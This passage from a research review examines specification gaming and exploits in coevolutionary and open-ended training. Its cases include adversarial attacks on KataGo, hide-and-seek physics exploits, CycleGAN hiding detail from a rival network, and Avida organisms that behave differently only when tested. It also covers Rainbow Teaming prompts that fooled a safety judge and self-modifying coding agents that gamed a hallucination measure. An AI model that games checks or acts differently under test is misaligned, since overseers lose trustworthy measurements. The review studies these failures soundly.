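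*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It compares four methods on simulated predator and prey robots, with ten runs per method and 75 billion simulation steps per run. To measure global progress, the researchers tested all 40 champion predators against all 40 champion prey, so most opponents came from other runs. Predators scored higher for faster captures, and each prey's score was one minus the predator's.

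| Method | How it chose opponents | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | At random from all past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | From a limited archive that discards weaker champions | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | From an archive shared by ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Ten strong opponents, with the rest used to check for real improvement | 0.572 | 0.720 |

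All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist method did so without periods of decline. It trains copies of ten robots against ten opponents for 20 generations, then tests them against all 80 opponents in the population. A copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better on that wider test. The wider test resembles a held-out measure, but it is also used to select which robots survive, so a designer would still need a separate test at the end.

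The Generalist champions did significantly better than those from each of the other methods, although individual contests varied a great deal. They also had odd weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey and had a high average score against dozens it had not met before, but one prey could beat it by moving back and forth, which made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot.

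### When one side always wins

Disengagement is easiest to see in a game used in Cartlidge and Bullock's 2002 paper, *Learning lessons from the common cold*. Each player has one or two strings of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. The "hosts" have one string each. The "parasites", which act as tests, have two, and a position counts as a one if either string has a one there. With random strings, a host has about 50 ones and a parasite about 75.

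If three hosts with 40, 50 and 60 ones face parasites with 70, 75 and 80, every host loses every game. The hosts all score zero, so selection can't favor the best of them, and random mutations accumulate. A parasite with only 55 ones would reveal the difference, because only the best host beats it. But this parasite loses a game that the other parasites would win, so selection tends to remove it. Rewarding testers only for winning can therefore eliminate the tests that learners need.

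Cartlidge and Bullock based their remedy on biology, where some parasites, such as the common cold, spread better if their hosts stay active. They gave parasites the highest reward when hosts won 25% of games, and less when hosts won more or fewer. In the example, the parasite with 55 ones loses a third of its games, so it now scores better than the parasites that win every game.

They compared this "reduced virulence" with the usual reward in populations of 25. In a representative run with the usual reward, the two sides improved at first, then disengaged from about generation 75 to 450 and drifted back towards the levels expected by chance. When the parasites had three strings, the two sides disengaged almost immediately and stayed disengaged. With reduced virulence, every run against three-string parasites stayed engaged, and both sides reached a higher level than under the usual reward.

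The second test used sorting networks, the problem Hillis had studied. The networks sorted lists of 13 numbers in 45 steps, the fewest known at the time, and each parasite was a set of 40 lists. Cartlidge and Bullock ran 30 trials per condition, each with the same amount of computation. They then properly tested the intended goal by measuring how many of all possible inputs the best network sorted correctly.

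Reduced virulence produced clearly better networks in populations of 25. The advantage shrank as the population grew to 50 and then 100. We would expect this if reduced virulence works by preventing disengagement, because the members of a small population are more likely to all lose at once. But Cartlidge and Bullock inferred disengagement from this pattern without measuring it directly, and they called the results suggestive, not conclusive.

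Disengagement is also stalled learning, since the winning side won fairly. The remedy, reduced virulence, is more awkward because it rewards testers for letting some faults through, while a designer wants tests that find as many faults as possible. A tester could presumably meet the 25% target by holding back, without teaching the hosts anything. Cartlidge and Bullock suspected that the fixed target may have kept their hosts from reaching a perfect string of ones, and planned to vary the reward according to how engaged the two sides were. In this case, a score that matches the designer's wishes less closely can train better agents, at least for a while.

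### Learning to beat current rivals

An agent can also become too specialised in beating the opponents it happens to meet. Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who learn to hit ever harder because their opponents react slowly, and neglect everything else.

Some invented numbers show how the score encourages this. A power hitter wins 95% of matches against slow opponents and 20% against quick ones. An all-round player wins 80% and 60%. If nine opponents in ten are slow, the power hitter wins

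$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 87.5\%$$

of matches, and the all-round player wins 78%. Against an even mix of slow and quick opponents, the power hitter would win only 57.5% and the all-round player 70%. Training on the current opponents picks the worse player and also gives it a flattering score.

Cliff and Miller saw something similar in their own pursuit simulations, where the robots' eyes could evolve too. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, and evaders evolved eyes at the sides or back. Cliff and Miller described both as "rather specially adapted" to what their opponents were doing at the time, although the eye placement looks like general progress.

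This is overfitting, and coevolution should eventually correct it as quicker players replace the slow ones. But coevolution may never correct a weakness that the whole population shares if no player happens to exploit it.

One treatment is resource sharing, which seldom succeeded with Williams's formulas. Here it gives extra credit for beating opponents that few others can beat, which keeps rare skills in the population.

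### Settling for easy scores

Ficici and Pollack (1998) used the term "mediocre stable state" for when coevolving agents stop improving because they have settled into an arrangement that gives each side an acceptable score. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players that take turns playing White. Two equally good players who try their hardest can each expect to win about half their games, but they can get the same score without playing good chess if each deliberately loses as Black.

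The arrangement is less stable than it sounds, because selection should favour a player that began trying to win as Black and so won some extra games. The populations would stay stuck only if playing well as Black required several changes at once, perhaps because the skill had never evolved.

Cartlidge's other example is harder to escape. One population generates coin tosses and another predicts them. The designer wants every predictor to guess heads and tails unpredictably. Instead, half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. Suppose a generator produces heads with probability $h$ and scores a point for each wrong prediction. Its average score is

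$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-h) + \tfrac{1}{2}h = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $h$ is. No generator can do better by changing its behaviour, so nothing pushes the predictors to change either. If the generators drift towards heads, predictors that guess heads become more common, and generators then gain by producing tails. The population as a whole is hard to beat, yet any single predictor would lose every time to an opponent that had noticed its habit.

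Deliberately losing as Black is specification gaming, because players get a respectable score by agreeing not to compete. The coin-toss case is better described as stalled learning, because no predictor loses on purpose and the population has found a genuine equilibrium. The designer's mistake is to expect a good individual from a method that only requires a good population. Ficici described this kind of mismatch between the intended solution concept and the one an algorithm implements.

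Funes, Sklar and colleagues found a "live and let live" problem among evolved players of Tron, a game in which players try not to crash into the trails they leave behind. Their system also let the programs play people, who were not part of that arrangement. People played 22,494 games in two months, but the programs' win rate rose only from 28% to 35%, so outside opponents don't by themselves produce fast progress.

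Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically for mediocre stability. He mentioned a human parallel, the informal truces between opposing trenches in the First World War, which commanders broke up by rotating troops and ordering raids. Rotating opponents could also break up an arrangement that depends on meeting the same partner. Rotation would help less with the chess players, because every possible partner has the same habit, or with PAIRED's adversary and antagonist, because their shared reward encouraged them to collude.

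### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The experiments above used small populations and simple controllers, so the failures might disappear with enough training. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is a good test of this because it learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself and plays far better than the best humans.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They kept KataGo frozen and let the attacker consult KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings.

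The attacker isn't good at Go. Human amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This cycle is like the one among the predators and prey.

In Go, players surround territory and capture groups of stones by filling all the empty points next to them. The attack works in outline as follows:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones inside KataGo's area.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
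3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it.
5. The attacker captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to win the game.

People can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on an online server. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

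Any copy of KataGo that discovered this attack during self-play would have won games with it, but self-play probably made the attack hard to discover because the same network judges the position for both sides. If the network rates the ring as safe, the attacking side rarely tries to surround it, and the defending side rarely has to learn to protect it. The exposure argument requires testers that can find a fault as well as benefit from it, and an opponent with the same fault is poorly suited to finding it.

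An earlier attack by the same team left a few stray stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that these stones were dead, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the computer scoring rules in use, the stones prevented KataGo from counting the territory, so the attacker won. Many Go players considered this a technicality, and in their view the attacker was gaming the specification. The researchers blocked the attack by changing when KataGo was allowed to pass. The ring attack, by contrast, wins under ordinary rules too, because it captures KataGo's stones.

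### Training KataGo against the attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding hand-made examples of the attack to KataGo's self-play training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender | 81% |
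| Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network | 78% |

The two kinds of extra training protected against attacks the defender had already faced. They failed against newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring-capturing attack. KataGo had learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general principle. The transformer's failure suggests that the weakness doesn't come only from the way convolutional networks process a board.

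The nine-round defence is the most relevant result here because it is a form of coevolution with an opponent dedicated to finding faults, and it still left a large gap. The test was severe, though, because the new attacker could practise against a frozen defender for as long as its budget allowed. A defender that kept learning might have adapted. The result also doesn't show that training on a fixed set of opponents would have done any better, since the test included no such program.

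Unlike the CoastRunners boat, KataGo was rewarded for what its designers wanted, which was winning, and it lost reward whenever an attacker captured a ring. It had learned a narrower skill than one would expect from its record. In principle, more and better attackers can correct this kind of failure, but not the boat's, because each successful attack lowers KataGo's reward.

### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

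DeepMind had tried to deal with narrow self-play several years earlier. AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league with three kinds of agent. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to improve, played one another and past members of the league. Main exploiters played the main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for strategies that the league as a whole handled badly.

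The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. DeepMind saved copies of them as opponents for the main agents and periodically reset them to a program that had learned by imitating human games. Resetting them could avoid the problem later seen in KataGo's self-play, because an exploiter could start from human strategies that the main agents had stopped using. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, credit the league with preventing the agents from converging on one strategy or forgetting old ones.

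AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three factions and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. This is strong evidence of skill against people playing normally, but much weaker evidence about the worst case, because KataGo had an even better record against people, and nobody on the rating ladder could practise for millions of games against a frozen copy of AlphaStar.

Like the main agents, the exploiters earned their reward by winning games. Training against them could prepare a main agent for an unfamiliar army, but, as with the opponents in Core War, it couldn't be relied on to correct a bug in the game itself.

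## Reported exploits in systems that were changing

OpenAI built an arena in a physics simulator for its hide-and-seek agents, and the arena had bugs. The hiders and seekers kept adapting to each other throughout training, so the experiment gives some idea of which bugs an opposing team can counter and which the designers have to fix.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, neither team scored and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 point whenever all of them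 were out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' score was the reverse. Agents earned nothing directly for using boxes or ramps.

| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
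| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock the boxes too | 458 million |

The figure for the sixth stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. But seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it.

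Whether surfing is specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted. Baker and colleagues count it as one of six strategies that show their method working, but they also list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies" in the environment. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers wanted inventive strategies that a person might try and that didn't exploit flaws in the physics. By that standard surfing is gaming, although it also helped the seekers find the hiders, which the reward was meant to encourage.

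The hiders took 70 to 80 million games to develop a defense against surfing, compared with about 10 million for their defense against ramps. The defense against surfing was also incomplete. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The bug stayed in the simulator, and the hiders only made it harder to use, as in the worked example where testers make an exploit rarer without eliminating it.

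Changing opponents probably helped here. If the seekers had trained against frozen hiders from the fourth stage, nothing would have discouraged them from surfing. Baker and colleagues didn't run that control. They did vary the arena, and surfing appeared only in versions with randomly placed walls. Agents in versions without walls stopped at the second or fourth stage, and apparently avoided the exploit only because they never developed strategies that complex.

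### Exploits that rivals could not answer

The hiders found other exploits that the seekers never countered. Dharna and colleagues report that in early builds, where the arena had no boundary, hiders learned to grab a wall and back away from the seekers indefinitely, using the wall as a shield. The designers stopped this by enclosing the arena and adding a 10-point penalty, ten times the reward for staying hidden, for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

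Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall and out of the arena. This was a stronger defence than locking the ramps. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so removing every ramp would also have prevented surfing. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings lists another exploit, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

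| Exploit | Team | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Surfing on boxes | Seekers | Hiders locked the boxes, when they had time |
| Running away for ever | Hiders | Designers added walls and a penalty |
| Pushing ramps through walls | Hiders | No reported answer from seekers or designers |
| Launching off a ramp | Seekers | No reported answer from hiders or designers |

Incentives don't explain the difference, because each team's gain was the other's loss. The seekers had an incentive to stop a hider from running away or removing a ramp, but they had no effective way to do it. The hiders had a long head start in unlimited space, and the seekers couldn't reach a ramp outside the arena. In contests like this, the exposure argument therefore also requires that the rules allow the rival an effective response.

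A variant of the game had the same problem. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food around an arena, rewarded seekers for collecting it, and gave hiders the negative of the seekers' score. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This protected the food, so the score was accurate, but the hiders avoided the construction that the designers had wanted to encourage.

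They also tried different penalties for hiders that went too close to the walls. In every version, the hiders learned to trap the seekers while the seekers were frozen and could not resist. With no penalty, they learned this in half as much training. With a penalty throughout the game, they took twice as long and learned to push the seekers with a box while staying near the centre.

In other systems, the rival can act but may not be able to detect the exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, an image-translation method that Chu and colleagues studied in 2017. One network turned aerial photographs into maps, another turned the maps back into photographs, and rival networks learned alongside them to tell generated images from real ones. A fixed rule also required each rebuilt photograph to match the original. A simple map can't show all the detail in a photograph, so the first network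 learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the rebuilt photograph even though that part of the map looked plain grey.

The hidden pattern was faint enough for the rival network to miss, at least at first. That network assessed whether the map looked real, which it did. Its training did not directly reward it for assessing whether the translation was faithful.

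### Organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from Avida, the artificial-life system that Zaman and colleagues used to study parasites. The case comes from research on mutation that Wilke and colleagues published in 2001.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations. Some organisms performed tasks that made their code run faster, so they copied themselves faster, which made the effects of mutation harder to isolate. To keep copying speeds constant, Ofria paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

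Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves faster than their parents in the main environment.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, so organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising. Organisms then evolved that randomly performed the tasks that made them copy faster on some occasions and skipped them on others. An organism that performs such a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test.

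Testing each mutant several times would have caught more of them. If an organism behaved independently in each test, it would get through five tests only about 3% of the time. Ofria's solution was to replace the separate test with a record of copying speeds along each line of descent. The system deleted any organism as soon as it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Theory had already suggested that an agent can defeat the exposure argument by behaving well only on tests that would expose it. In Avida, short programs that could not reason about an experimenter did this. The random strategy works even when programs cannot recognise tests, so testers would need to test repeatedly as well as disguise their tests.

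The population evolved freely, but its filter changed only when Ofria rewrote it. The case is therefore good evidence that open-ended evolution can get around a fixed filter, but much weaker evidence about filters that also evolve. The final fix resembles continuous monitoring, which Sheth and colleagues' argument about unpredictability does not rule out.

### Varied prompts and a fixed judge

Other systems combine open-ended search with a fixed score. Rainbow Teaming, for example, searches for varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, so that developers can fix its weaknesses. Like Digital Red Queen, it keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid. It repeatedly takes a prompt from the grid, alters it to suit a chosen cell, and replaces that cell's current prompt if a judge rates the new one higher.

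The prompts keep changing, but the rest of the system is much less open-ended. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) lists among its limitations that people define the grid's categories in advance and that the grid's size caps how many prompts it can hold.

The initial version used a classifier as the judge and scored each prompt by the probability that the classifier assigned to the response being unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts that worked on the target model, but also prompts so unusual that they caused the classifier to mark safe responses as unsafe. Many of these misleading prompts ended up in the grid, although they were useless for finding weaknesses in the target.

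Keeping a varied collection may have helped the problem spread. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that a prompt that works in one category can often work in another after small changes. A prompt that fools the classifier could spread in the same way, since every cell used the same classifier. Once such a prompt had a score of 0.99, a prompt that really worked but scored 0.95 could not replace it.

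The researchers switched to a judge that compared responses instead of scoring each one separately, which Samvelyan said was more resistant to exploitation. The search itself had not corrected the fault. A similar failure occurred in ACES, where a language model wrote programming puzzles that caused the labelling model to assign wrong labels.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied open-ended search to agents that edit their own code. The underlying language model stays the same, and the agents change the program around it, such as their tools and the steps they follow. The search starts with a single agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it works as follows:

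1. The system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The system scores the new agent on a set of coding tasks.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Agents can't change the archive's rules or how the system chooses parents, and the benchmark stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could let the tasks evolve too.

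Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, agents must fix problems in existing Python projects, often by editing several files. In Polyglot, they mostly write a solution in a single file, in one of several programming languages. The researchers then tested the best agent from each search on the other benchmark.

| Agent | Score on SWE-bench | Score on Polyglot |
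|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Best agent evolved on Polyglot | 24.5% | 30.7% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that these gains reflect general skill, not overfitting or tricks that work on only one benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench is good evidence for this, because it did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, at 4.5 percentage points. This may not be a sign of gaming, since Polyglot gives agents little practice at editing several files. A trick could also transfer if both benchmarks have the same weakness.

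There is clearer evidence that selection inflated the scores. During the search on Polyglot, the system scored each agent on at most 50 tasks, and the best agent's score on those tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Noise alone could explain this, because the top scorer among many agents is likely to have benefited from luck as well as ability.

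In a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues also tried using the system to reduce hallucination, where a language model makes things up. Some agents improved the measure of hallucination without fixing the hallucination itself. Protecting the selection rule from the agents doesn't prevent this. An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to change the behaviour the measure depends on, and the system will then select it as an improvement. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something the designer wants, self-modification could make the problem worse over generations.

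Their experiments came close to testing whether open-ended search makes gaming more or less common. One control had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. It scored lower on both benchmarks, but the experiments did not compare how often agents gamed them. The archive helps reviewers look for gaming because it records every agent's ancestors and code changes, so they can trace a suspicious improvement back to the edit that produced it.

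### Why collections of anecdotes cannot give a rate

Most of these cases come from collections of stories that researchers chose because they were surprising. Dharna and colleagues published 26 anecdotes in August 2026, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. In their call for contributions, they asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave reward hacking as an example. They also approached people who had already told them such stories. Lehman and colleagues similarly chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Neither collection includes a count of the runs in which nothing unusual happened.

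Without that count, the number of stories about each kind of training is weak evidence of how often exploits occur. Suppose 1,000 projects use fixed objectives, 100 use coevolution, and exploits occur in 5% of each. A complete collection would contain 50 stories about fixed objectives and five about coevolution, even though the rates are equal. If coevolution doubled the rate, there would still be only ten stories about it. Real collections are even less reliable evidence of the rates because people choose which stories to submit and editors choose which to publish.

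It can be hard to establish how often even one exploit occurs. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders who ran away for ever would always win. Packt Hub reports that hiders learned to do this only "in rare cases". Both could be right if few training runs discovered the strategy but it always worked once discovered. A designer assessing the risk would need to know both how often training produces the strategy and how often it then succeeds.

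Retellings can also lose details. Dharna and colleagues' account of the Avida case ends with the organisms that stopped copying themselves during tests. It omits the organisms that got past Ofria's first fix by acting at random, although these are probably more useful to someone designing a better test.

Hide-and-seek would be a good environment for measuring how often agents exploit bugs, because Baker and colleagues released their code and the exploits are already known. An experimenter could train many pairs of teams in the same buggy arena, let both sides adapt in half of the runs, freeze one side in the rest, and count how often agents used each exploit. Baker and colleagues' default model took 34 hours to reach the fourth stage on OpenAI's hardware, and surfing appeared only after more than twice as many games, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible for a well-funded lab.

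## Systems that evolve their own objectives

The hide-and-seek teams kept adapting to each other, but under a fixed reward written by a person. In the strongest version of the claim, nobody writes the agents' objective, so they should have no faulty score to exploit. Researchers have built several kinds of system that come close to this, but in each of them people still decide something that determines which behaviour lasts.

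### Survival as the only test

Tierra, the 1991 world of self-copying programs, goes furthest in letting a system evolve its own objectives. *Evolving Parallel Computation* (Thearling and Ray, 1997) describes how it works. A person writes a single ancestor program of 80 bytes. The program finds its own beginning and end in memory, calculates its length, requests a block of the same size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then starts running on its own processor. The operating system kills old programs when memory fills up and flips bits at random so that copies vary.

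Tierra doesn't calculate a fitness score, but it gives programs roughly equal processor time, so shorter programs finish copying sooner and leave more descendants. In a typical run, parasites much smaller than the ancestor appear early and copy themselves by running their neighbours' code. Programs that can copy themselves without help eventually shrink to as few as 22 bytes.

The shrinking programs had no assigned task, so they weren't gaming anything, but a designer who had hoped for complex programs would still be disappointed. The Avida organisms stopped copying themselves during tests, which counts as gaming only because Ofria wanted copying speeds to stay level.

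Thearling and Ray wanted Tierra to evolve programs that use several processors at once. They added an instruction that gives a program an extra processor, and wrote an ancestor that used two. In the run they describe most fully, programs only became shorter during a long first phase. Then programs with four processors took over. They were longer, at 44 bytes instead of 36, but copied themselves about 30% faster. Programs with eight and then sixteen processors followed. Some contained instructions that only padded the program to a length its processors could divide evenly.

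Programs evolved to run in parallel because parallelism speeds up copying. The system also allowed a program's processors to do different jobs, but this didn't evolve because copying a block of memory doesn't require it. The researchers hoped that a larger, networked world would pose problems that required this division of labour. A designer who wants a particular behaviour from such a world has to make that behaviour help programs reproduce. This is an indirect way of writing a specification, and the designer can get it wrong.

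### Rewards that evolve

Tierra's programs change only between generations. An agent that also learns during its life needs a reward to learn from, and evolution can supply one. Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, gave simulated creatures two inherited neural networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and the creature adjusted it to reach situations that the first network rated highly. The creatures received no outside score, and their survival and reproduction depended on eating and avoiding predators. Populations that could both learn and evolve tended to last longer than those that could do only one.

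A creature's inner reward in this design can be wrong, for example if it is high when a predator is near. Evolution tends to remove such errors because creatures that have them get killed.

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, studied the gap between inner reward and fitness. They searched through many possible reward functions and rated each by the fitness of the agents that learned from it. In one experiment, an agent gained fitness only by eating food from boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best inner reward in that version also rewarded opening boxes, although opening a box did nothing for fitness by itself. This let the agent learn to open boxes before the food arrived, while an agent rewarded only for eating would have had nothing to learn from until then.

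A reward for opening boxes is a hackable proxy for eating under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but it was the better reward for an agent with a limited life. A mismatch between reward and goal is therefore not always a fault, and sometimes it makes learning possible. But the experimenters had written the measure of fitness. If that measure had been faulty, their search would have found the inner reward that best served it.

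The search also depends on the environments it runs in. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) combined four generic drives into an inner reward and searched for the mixture that best helped a standard learning algorithm. The chosen reward helped on the training tasks and on one task the search had not used, where it beat both the task's own reward and a reward for novelty. A reward designed using knowledge of which events mattered in that task did better still.

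The agents were then given a reset action that had not been available during the search. Learning collapsed, and agents with the searched reward did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. Resetting probably let them collect the same inner rewards repeatedly, much as the CoastRunners boat kept returning to its three targets. This is one of the few experiments that tests an evolved or searched objective against a new shortcut, and the objective did not protect against it. A search that had included the reset action might well have rejected that reward.

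### Rewards that change across a lineage

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, removed the separate search and let rewards change while the population lived. The simulated world is a patch of ground 20 metres square, where plants grow from light and creatures called Ents eat, move, trade and reproduce. Ents use reinforcement learning, and their reward has several components, each with its own coefficient.

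Bailey calls the method RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. It works as follows:

1. An Ent inherits from its mother a coefficient for each component of the reward, along with an expectation of how much reward that component will bring over time.
2. It lives and learns under those coefficients.
3. When it becomes a parent, it passes on new versions of both the coefficients and the expectations, modified in light of its own experience.

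The experiments threatened the population's survival in ways that called for large changes in behaviour. The Ents gave up a behaviour that their initial reward encouraged but that eventually harmed them, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items in their world. Bailey did not intervene or reward survival directly.

Giving up a harmful but rewarded behaviour is the closest thing in this literature to a system repairing its own faulty reward. Bailey points out that with a fixed reward, an agent can only find new ways of meeting the same objective. But "harmful" here means harmful to the Ents. Suppose a designer wanted Ents to give each other coins, which this world allows, but giving coins used energy and brought the giver no benefit. The same process that removed a harmful reward could then, without malfunctioning, remove the reward for giving coins, and the designer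 would lose the wanted behaviour.

Bailey does not expect such a world to have a single measure of success, and warns that the process may settle on something less than the best. That is reasonable for a model of an ecosystem, but the results cannot show whether RULE reduces specification gaming, because the Ents had no outside goal that they could fail to meet.

### Habitats

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves rewards as computer programs. It keeps a population of pairs, each made up of a reward program and a policy trained on it. The researchers tested it in four simulated worlds: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", and a card table where an agent can draw cards, hold one and place others in three slots. The card table has no built-in task, and the researchers discarded the built-in rewards of the other three.

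Each generation has the same steps:

1. Every new reward program gets a new policy, trained from scratch. Older policies stay as they were.
2. Every policy runs under every reward in the population. This gives a matrix in which the entry $F[i,j]$ is the score of policy $i$ under reward $j$.
3. The system keeps the pairs that meet a survival condition.
4. A language model called the Planner reads the matrix, chooses parents from among the survivors, and describes the new rewards it wants.
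5. A second prompt, the Mutator, turns each description into code.

Pair $i$ survives if

$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \quad \text{and} \quad F[i,i] > F[\text{random}, i].$$

Each pair's policy must score at least as high on that pair's reward as every other policy in the population, and higher than a policy that acts at random.

Some invented scores for the card table show how this works.

| Policy trained to | Score for passing every turn | Score for cards in ascending order | Score for three consecutive cards |
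|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every turn | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Put cards in ascending order | 10 | 60 | 5 |
| Place three consecutive cards | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Act at random | 11 | 8 | 1 |

The reward for ascending order dies out because the policy trained on consecutive cards scores higher on it. In one real run, a policy trained on a reward called The Composite Arithmetic Solver similarly displaced the specialists for four other rewards. The population became less diverse until the Planner and Mutator produced new rewards that combined patterns, prime numbers and divisibility.

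The reward for passing every turn is trivial, but it survives easily. Its policy gets a perfect score, which no other policy can beat, and a random policy passes only about one turn in nine. Easy rewards can therefore meet the survival condition, and they may have an advantage because a policy is more likely to master them within its training budget. The prompts also favor such rewards, since they instruct the Mutator to keep rewards as simple as possible and the Planner to propose simpler ones when policies are struggling to learn.

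### What the diversity figures measure

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two reduced versions. Direct Mutation has no Planner, and Independent Generation writes each reward without using parents. All three used the same survival condition, and each ran three times in each world.

| Method | Final diversity | Final specialist quality |
|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Direct Mutation | 0.22 | 0.82 |
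| Independent Generation | 0.16 | 0.75 |

Final diversity under Habitats was 1.8 times that under Direct Mutation and 2.5 times that under Independent Generation. Diversity is the average cosine distance between policies' rows of scores, after each column is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because each method generates its own rewards, the figures describe differences within each population and are not on a common scale.

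A trivial reward can raise this measure too. In the invented table, the policy that passes every turn is at the maximum distance of 1 from both of the others, while the two policies that arrange cards are only 0.2 apart. A policy also gets the maximum score for specialist quality if it is the best in the population at its own reward, even if it does badly on that reward.

The evolved rewards were not trivial. On the card table, they progressed from ascending order to equal spacing and then to consecutive runs. In the moving worlds, policies learned to crawl, jump on the spot and gallop backwards. But much of the pressure towards interesting rewards came from the prompts, which called for interesting and diverse behaviour and listed earlier rewards that the Mutator must not repeat. The description of the cheetah even gave running backwards as an example, so the backward gallop, which the paper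 presents as its clearest discovery, was partly prompted. Diversity also depended on the language model. On the card table, Gemini 4 Argon produced 62% more diversity than the default Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The researchers did include one outside test, a set of ten card tasks fixed before evolution began, such as reaching a target sum or alternating odd and even cards. After evolution, they froze 15 policies from each run and trained a controller to choose among them. With 10,000 episodes of training, the Habitats controller had a win rate of 62%, counting ties as half a win, against policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. The win rate was 53% for Direct Mutation and 47% for Independent Generation. By average score, the Habitats controller beat training from scratch on three tasks, matched it on five, and did worse on two.

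This is decent evidence that the evolved skills were reusable, but the comparison doesn't count the resources used to evolve them. Several of the tasks also closely resembled rewards that Habitats had evolved itself, including ascending order, matching triplets and a "sandwich" of two equal cards around a different one.

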